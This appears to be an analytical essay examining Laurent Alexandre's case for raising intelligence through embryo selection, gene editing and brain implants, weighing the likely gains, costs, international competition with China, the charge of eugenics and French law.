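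Alexandre's main complaint about school is that it does not close gaps, and embryo selection would hardly close them either. If every couple in a country chose the best of ten embryos using a score with an R² of 0.19, average IQ would rise by about 7 points. But the standard deviation would fall only from 15 to about 14.5, because selection leaves the genetic differences between couples almost unchanged. People of non-European ancestry would probably gain less, since the databases behind the scores come mostly from people of Western European descent. Equalising intelligence would require helping some families much more than others, which is a different policy from a right for everyone.

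More embryos would help, but with diminishing returns. The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* describes a technique that makes eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin. The technique has already produced healthy mice and could one day supply human embryos in industrial quantities. With 1,000 embryos and Nucleus's score, the formula gives a gain of 15 points, only about twice the gain from ten embryos.

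### Editing the embryo

Germline editing has no such limit in principle, because it doesn't depend on which embryos the parents produce. An editing tool such as CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell changes the sequence when it repairs the cut. Doctors could use this on a disease caused by one faulty gene, but thousands of variants influence intelligence, each with a very small effect.

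In a simplified example, if a score with an R² of 0.19 consisted of 1,000 equally important variants, each present in half of all gene copies, one copy of a favourable variant would add about 0.3 IQ points. Editors would then have to make about 24 correct changes in one embryo to match the 7 points gained by choosing among ten embryos.

They would also have to know which variants cause the difference, whereas embryo selection works with variants that are merely near the causal ones. They would have to avoid damage elsewhere in the DNA, because the child would pass it on. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another company that scores embryos for intelligence, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial interest in saying that selection comes first, but his caution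 fits the biology. Germline editing for intelligence is still only a research idea.

### What brain implants do

An implant could help someone who is already alive, so it suits Alexandre's sense of urgency better than embryo selection does. Today's devices mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Surgeons place electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move or speak, the electrodes record neurons firing, and software translates the pattern into cursor movements or words.

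Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received his implant in January 2024 and used it to play chess on a computer. The company had implanted 12 people by September 2025. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford described a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease and could produce 62 words a minute through her implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These results are remarkable for the patients, but healthy people can already move a cursor and talk without an implant.

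Memory research has come closest to enhancement. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer stimulated each patient's brain when it detected that the brain was storing words badly, which made the patients about 15 percent more likely to recall the words. The study showed this gain on only one task, in people with a brain disorder, during stimulation. No implant is known to have raised the general intelligence of a healthy person, and surgeons have good reason not to try, since opening the skull risks bleeding and infection.

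Alexandre could reply that an implant need not make the brain cleverer if it connects the brain to AI. But the ability would then come from the AI, which anyone with a phone can already use, and the implant would only make the connection faster.

### Will it be cheap?

Alexandre bases his forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that implants would fall in price as mobile phones did. The comparison is fair for the chip inside the implant, but it has little bearing on the cost of the surgeon, the operating theatre or the aftercare. Cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear, have been on sale since the 1980s and still cost tens of thousands of dollars with surgery in the United States. Neuralink inserts its electrodes with a robot, so automation may make the operation cheaper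 too.

Embryo selection has the same mixture of costs. Reading DNA has become affordable, which is one reason testing embryos for complex traits became possible, according to the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. But savings on computing don't automatically reach the customer. Nucleus charged 5,999 dollars at its launch in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and still charged about 6,000 in November 2026. UC Davis quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some parents pay up to 50,000 dollars for services that include IQ screening.

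All of this comes on top of IVF, which the US health department puts at 15,000 to 20,000 dollars a cycle. Even if Nucleus gave its analysis away, a couple paying 15,000 dollars for IVF would save less than a third of the total. Fortune (2025) reports that automation could cut the cost of IVF substantially, but women would still need hormone injections and egg collection, which couples who can conceive without help would otherwise avoid.

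Alexandre's proposal may still be affordable for a rich state, even if his comparison with phones is wrong. France has about 650,000 births a year. If each took two attempts at IVF, at 4,000 euros per attempt, the total cost would be about 5 billion euros a year, a small fraction of what the country spends on education. The proposal would need public money and thousands of additional specialists.

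### Will it come in time?

In the same interview, Alexandre said that AI would overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days, which means between about 2026 and 2029. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would come of age around 2045. Even if every French baby born from 2028 onwards came from a selected embryo, the oldest would be 22 in 2050, and people from selected embryos would make up about one in fifteen of those aged 20 to 64.

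The gain from embryo selection is also small compared with the pace Alexandre claimed for AI. He claimed that ChatGPT was gaining 3 points a month, and at that rate AI would need about ten weeks to gain the 7 points that Nucleus promises from choosing among ten embryos.

Shai Carmi, a co-author of the 2019 study, thought that larger gains, particularly for IQ, might be possible "in 20 years or so", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. That is close to Alexandre's date of 2040, but even with better scores, the children would still need to grow up. Only implants could help adults quickly, and they have the least evidence behind them as a way to raise intelligence.

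### What he recommends now

Since 2025 Alexandre's practical advice has focused on learning and work instead. *Ne faites plus d'études*, which he wrote with Olivier Babeau, calls for what de Pape describes as a cognitive revolution through self-teaching, very short courses and skilled use of AI systems. Alexandre told de Pape that if he were 18 he would start a company at once. He also said that universities had admitted young people who lacked the intelligence or courage, and that competing with AI takes a lot of work. He gives effort more weight here than he did in his 2023 account of reading ability.

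In his November 2026 interview about *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance*, his book on the coming election, he also wants France to redesign its courses so that young people learn to work with AI, and to replace ministers, prefects and other senior officials with people who understand it. A government could begin these changes and the limits he wants on AI within one presidential term, and none of them involves altering anyone's brain.

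This doesn't show that he has given up on enhancement, since books about universities and an election deal with the next few years, and he always placed the transhumanist stage later. But in 2023 he wrote that enhancement would be parents' only hope of securing a future for their children. That isn't so if a young person can now stay competitive by working hard and learning to use AI well.

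## China, competition between countries and the charge of eugenics

Alexandre also wants France to hurry because of competition from other countries. In his 2023 article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he asks what would become of European babies if nobody enhanced them while the Chinese and Americans produced gifted children "à la chaîne" (on an assembly line). He writes that a large share of Chinese people and 38 percent of Americans want to use biotechnology to raise their babies' IQ.

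Alexandre had been making the claim about China for years. In November 2014 he told a transhumanist conference in Paris that the Chinese had launched "intellectual eugenics". The source for this is *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a hostile account narrated by a fictional cyborg and written by Pièces et main d’œuvre, a group that campaigns against technology in general. His L'Express column of 8 February 2018, listed in the Mines Paris bibliography, has a headline calling China "ultratranshumaniste".

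The reasoning comes from his view of the AI race. He told Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l’IA et de la robotique*, that Europe had become a digital colony of the United States and would soon be one of China. He also said that competition between companies and between states ruled out stopping AI research. When Elon Musk called for strict American regulation, other Silicon Valley executives replied that it would leave the field to China. Alexandre expects competition to defeat restrictions on embryo enhancement in the same way. Yet in the same interview he predicted that geopolitics would eventually shift from rivalry between China and California to a struggle inside the network joining human brains to AI.

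### What the surveys asked

Gènéthique, a French site that campaigns against embryo selection, summarised a column Alexandre wrote in Le Monde in September 2015. He reported that 38 percent of Indians and 39 percent of Chinese were ready to increase people's abilities, mostly mental ones, and that the Chinese "wouldn't think twice" about raising their children's IQ. The summary doesn't name the survey or give its sample size. Even if these figures are accurate, most Chinese respondents did not say yes, and the one-point difference between China and India is negligible.

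The American figure is easier to trace and probably comes from a survey of 6,823 people that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in Science in 2023. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, respondents had to imagine that they were already going through IVF and that screening was free and safe. Under those conditions, 38 percent said they were more likely than not to use it to select for educational attainment. Alexandre presents this as a wish to raise a baby's IQ. But the question excluded the cost, the risk and the hormone injections, which are most of the reasons to refuse. About 1 American baby in 40 comes from IVF, so if 38 percent of IVF parents selected embryos this way, they would account for about 1 percent of births.

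Approval also varies with the purpose of selection and with what people read before answering. In another American survey covered by the review, 72 to 77 percent approved of selecting embryos for health conditions, but only 30 to 36 percent approved of selecting them for traits. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that approval fell when people read a list of concerns before answering. Most of the shift was towards being unsure, and disapproval rose only slightly.

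The best evidence on China weighs against Alexandre's headline. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that Sun Yat-sen University published in 2019. More than 60 percent of the Chinese public supported gene editing to treat adults and children, but nearly 70 percent did not support it for non-medical purposes such as raising IQ. At most about 30 percent therefore supported non-medical editing, which is close to the American figure for traits, although the Chinese survey asked about editing and the American one about selection.

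He may be right that Europeans are more reluctant. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* (Ormond, Kijewski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,855 people and found that 9 percent supported editing body cells to enhance mental ability, and even fewer supported editing embryos. French views may differ from Swiss ones, but the gap is large.

### What China has done

Alexandre tends to refer to "the Chinese" without distinguishing between what people tell pollsters, what laboratories study and what the government intends. His main example of research is a project at BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute. In a 2014 interview that Gènéthique summarises, he said that BGI had been involved in sequencing the DNA of 2,200 people with IQs of at least 160, and he took this as a sign that China was looking for the genes behind the highest IQs.

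The project did exist, and its researchers wanted to compare very bright volunteers with ordinary people and find variants that were more common among the bright ones, but it produced no list of genius genes. The New Atlantis recalls that one of the project's scientists mused to the New Yorker about "tweaks" in the womb that would improve the brain. However, most of the DNA came from gifted Americans whom Robert Plomin had recruited, according to a 2013 report in Nature.

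The closest published result is a study by Delilah Zabaneh, Plomin and colleagues in Molecular Psychiatry. They compared 1,238 Americans with an average IQ of about 170 with 8,172 other people. The resulting genetic score explained 1.6 percent of IQ differences in the normal range. Using such a score to choose among ten embryos would add about 2 IQ points at most. Finding the remaining genetic influences would require hundreds of thousands of participants, even if they were all highly intelligent.

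In another well-known Chinese case, unrelated to intelligence, the researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited with CRISPR. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chen and colleagues report that neither girl had the intended 32-letter deletion and that the procedure also changed other parts of their DNA. The team had also washed the father's sperm before IVF, which by itself prevents transmission of the virus.

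Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and had other people take blood tests in place of the couples. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Chen and colleagues don't accept that he was simply a rogue. The state had given him generous funding and a place in its top talent programme. The People's Daily website celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story after condemnation from abroad.

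China has since tightened its law. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law now ban implanting edited embryos in people or animals. Laboratory research on embryos remains legal, but public money may not fund editing meant to produce a child. A 2020 study of 96 countries found none that allowed such editing. According to Gènéthique's *Designer babies between now and 2030*, Alexandre forecast in 2015 that techniques for engineering embryos would emerge by 2025 and that governments would probably liberalise them in the medium term. The techniques have emerged in laboratories, but governments have not liberalised them.

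The rules on selecting embryos without editing them are looser. China's 2003 standards for fertility clinics direct embryo testing towards families at risk of genetic disease. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (2025) cites evidence that polygenic screening has nevertheless taken place in China. But the companies the article describes as selling it are American, including one that was preparing to offer selection for IQ. Singapore, whose high scores Alexandre admires, does not permit polygenic screening.

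There is more reason to worry about the Chinese state than about Chinese parents. The New Atlantis article, which the hawkish Hudson Institute also carries, points to a 2021 five-year plan that aims to improve the "quality" of the population at birth. It cites a Reuters investigation that found BGI had developed its prenatal test with the Chinese army. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which a Chinese laboratory put a human gene for brain development into eleven monkeys. Six died, and the researchers reported better cognitive performance in the rest. A government that enforced a one-child policy with abortions and sterilisations might well interfere in reproduction again. But its policy on "population quality" has so far concerned birth defects, and none of this amounts to a programme for raising IQ.

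So the United States is the country where parents can openly buy embryo selection for intelligence. In August 2026, *Génétique : derrière les promesses de bébé sur mesure, un projet suprémaciste ?*, published by the French magazine Socialter, accused American companies of passing off a supremacist ideology as science.

### What a head start would be worth

If China did what Alexandre fears, and universal selection raised its average IQ by the 7 points that Nucleus's figures imply, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would more than triple, from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 220. If a few exceptional people do most of the inventing, this would be a real advantage, and Alexandre is right not to judge it by the average alone.

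IVF accounts for only about 3 percent of Chinese births. If all those couples selected embryos and nobody else did, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would grow by about 7 percent. The score would probably also work less well in China than in Europe.

Europe would also have time to see whether the method works before copying it. If France adopted universal selection five years after China, five of the forty-five age groups between 20 and 64 would be selected in China but not in France. If selection adds 7 IQ points per person, the average in France's workforce would be less than 1 point lower, and the gap would later close. Five years is a very long time in AI, where a new model is useful on the day of its release, but a selected embryo needs twenty years to reach working age.

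### Is it eugenics?

Five days before the column on China, L'Express published another by Alexandre under the headline "Encourageons les femmes douées à avoir plus d'enfants" ("Let's encourage gifted women to have more children"). This is advice rather than a forecast. Francis Galton, who coined the word eugenics in 1883, also wanted talented people to have larger families.

Singapore tried a version of it in 1984, when the government gave the children of graduate mothers priority in choosing schools. Voters were furious, and the government dropped the scheme the following year. The method would also raise IQ only slightly. Women in the top tenth for IQ average about 26 points above the mean. If they had twice as many children as other women, the average IQ of mothers, counted once per child, would rise by 2.4 points. A mother supplies half of her child's genes, so at a heritability of 50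 percent the children's average would rise by about 0.6 points. Even if gifted women tended to marry gifted men, the gain would stay below 1 point per generation.

Alexandre has also appealed to the fear of degeneration, a main motive for eugenics a century ago. *¿Hacia un futuro transhumano?* (Galliano, 2019) quotes him as warning that weaker natural selection will let the human genome deteriorate, above all in the brain, and that the new medicine is therefore necessary. Every child carries several dozen new mutations, but most are harmless and any decline would take many generations to matter, so this is no reason to act by 2040.

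The biologist Jacques Testart, who helped produce France's first IVF baby in 1982, put the charge of eugenics to Alexandre in a debate for the magazine La Vie. Testart called eugenics "another word for transhumanism", according to the summary in Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018). Alexandre did not deny the connection, but he distinguished "negative" eugenics, in which doctors examine an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it, from "positive" eugenics, in which they choose among several embryos or alter one.

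Testart replied that embryo selection does both at once. He was right, because ranking ten embryos and implanting the first means rejecting the other nine. He added that having many embryos outside the body makes selection far more eugenic than abortion.

They disagreed just as sharply about competition between countries. Alexandre said that France should adopt the new technologies on a massive scale or be left behind. Testart answered that a country that falls behind in a race towards the edge may be better placed to survive, and proposed that the UN organise citizens' conventions to set legally binding limits. Alexandre doubted that politicians could plan that far ahead, saying that Western governments think fifteen days ahead and the Chinese government fifty years.

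The researchers Tritsch and Mariani raise a different objection in *Is Transhumanism a Sham?*, published on the website of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, though the views are their own. They call Alexandre a "zealous apostle" of transhumanism and say that treating IQ as a reliable measure of intelligence brings with it the temptation of eugenics. They also expect enhancement to divide people into two classes, even though they accept that the technology will become cheaper.

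Their point about IQ matters more here than it would in an argument about schools, because parents who select on a narrow measure can't undo the choice later. Their confidence about machines is harder to defend now. They dismissed the fear that AI might surpass human intelligence as a misunderstanding of what intelligence is, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

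By the ordinary definition, which includes private choices that add up, Alexandre's programme is eugenic. He has hardly hidden it. In the 2014 interview he announced "the eugenics century" and described a slide in four stages:

1. Embryos with mental disabilities disappear.
2. Diseases that kill children before 15 disappear.
3. Parents select "good" embryos, and genetic disease in general goes.
4. Doctors modify the embryo itself.

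He also accused the state of "schizophrenia" because it treats eugenics as a crime while routinely screening pregnancies for Down syndrome. This is a fair challenge, and calling him a eugenicist doesn't answer it. Twentieth-century eugenics was wrong because governments sterilised and killed people they judged inferior. A couple choosing an embryo does neither, so opponents have to explain what is still wrong when nobody is forced.

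Galliano reports some objections. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that children could reproach their parents for having fixed their destiny. This objection is stronger against gene editing than against embryo selection, because a child from a selected embryo would not otherwise have existed, so the parents haven't altered anyone. The philosopher Michael Sandel fears a loss of humility and solidarity. He and Luc Ferry also warn that expensive genetic engineering would create new inequalities between families, the danger Alexandre says he wants to avert.

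### Does free choice survive competition?

Defenders of transhumanism reply that the new eugenics is "democratic". As Galliano describes their position, parents would decide instead of the state, and equality would extend from law to genes. Alexandre adds his argument about fairness to families of modest means, and writes that "neuroconservatives" who refuse the techniques on humanist grounds are leading France towards a revolution. But he also says that everything must be done to prevent an "aristocracy of intelligence" from manipulating everyone else, and he includes a neuronal dictatorship among the futures he sketches.

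The fairness argument has some force. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families already buy a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. A French ban does not stop a rich couple from flying to the United States. But lifting the ban would help poorer families only if the state also paid, and even universal selection would leave the gaps between people almost as wide.

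His appeal to parental choice is weaker, mainly because he doesn't seem to believe in it himself. At the 2014 conference he said that 28 percent of Americans would select a more intelligent baby, and that the others would not hold out for long unless they wanted their children to be the first group's servants. His 2023 remark about parents' "only hope" suggests the same. Pièces et main d'œuvre reply that people are free to refuse a technology only until society reorganises itself around it. They give the example of the smartphone, which no law requires anyone to own.

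Competitive pressure varies in degree, though. Parents already feel pushed to pay for private tutoring, and few people would call that coercion. A gain of 3 to 7 points is well below the usual gap between two people, so going without it would not make anyone a servant, and parents could still realistically refuse. If the gain were 40 points, refusing might ruin a child's prospects, and parents would have no real choice. So Alexandre's reply that parents are free to refuse becomes weaker as the techniques improve.

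His enforceable right to intelligence would involve the state again. To enforce it, a court would need an official standard of ability, an approved genetic score and a public budget. Parents might still be free to decline, but officials would have decided which inherited qualities were worth promoting. That is closer to the older eugenics than a private purchase is, even if its purpose is equality.

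### What French law forbids

Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code prohibits any eugenic practice that aims to organise the selection of people ("tendant à l'organisation de la sélection des personnes"). It also forbids altering genetic characteristics in order to change a person's descendants, with an exception for research on preventing and treating disease. Article 214-1 of the Penal Code punishes organising such selection with up to thirty years in prison and a fine of 7.5 million euros.

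The Public Health Code also restricts the choice of embryo by individual couples, which might not count as organised selection. Article L. 2131-4 allows doctors to test an embryo's DNA only in exceptional circumstances, typically when a couple are highly likely to have a child with a particularly serious genetic disease that is incurable at the time of diagnosis. The test may look only for that disease and for ways to prevent or treat it. Selecting embryos for IQ is therefore illegal in France, even if the parents choose it freely and regardless of who pays.

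France is currently debating a much smaller step. Gènéthique's *Et si la présence de cellules aneuploïdes au sein d’un embryon pouvait* (2026) reports that several deputies have proposed allowing DPI-A, a test that counts an embryo's chromosomes. The test detects conditions such as Down syndrome and does not predict intelligence.

In Gènéthique's *Nous sommes dans une phase d’installation d’une forme d’eugénisme, invisible à lui-même* (2026), the philosopher Danielle Moyse still sees a form of eugenics "invisible à lui-même" (invisible to itself) taking hold. Alexandre said much the same in 2014 when he accused the state of schizophrenia.
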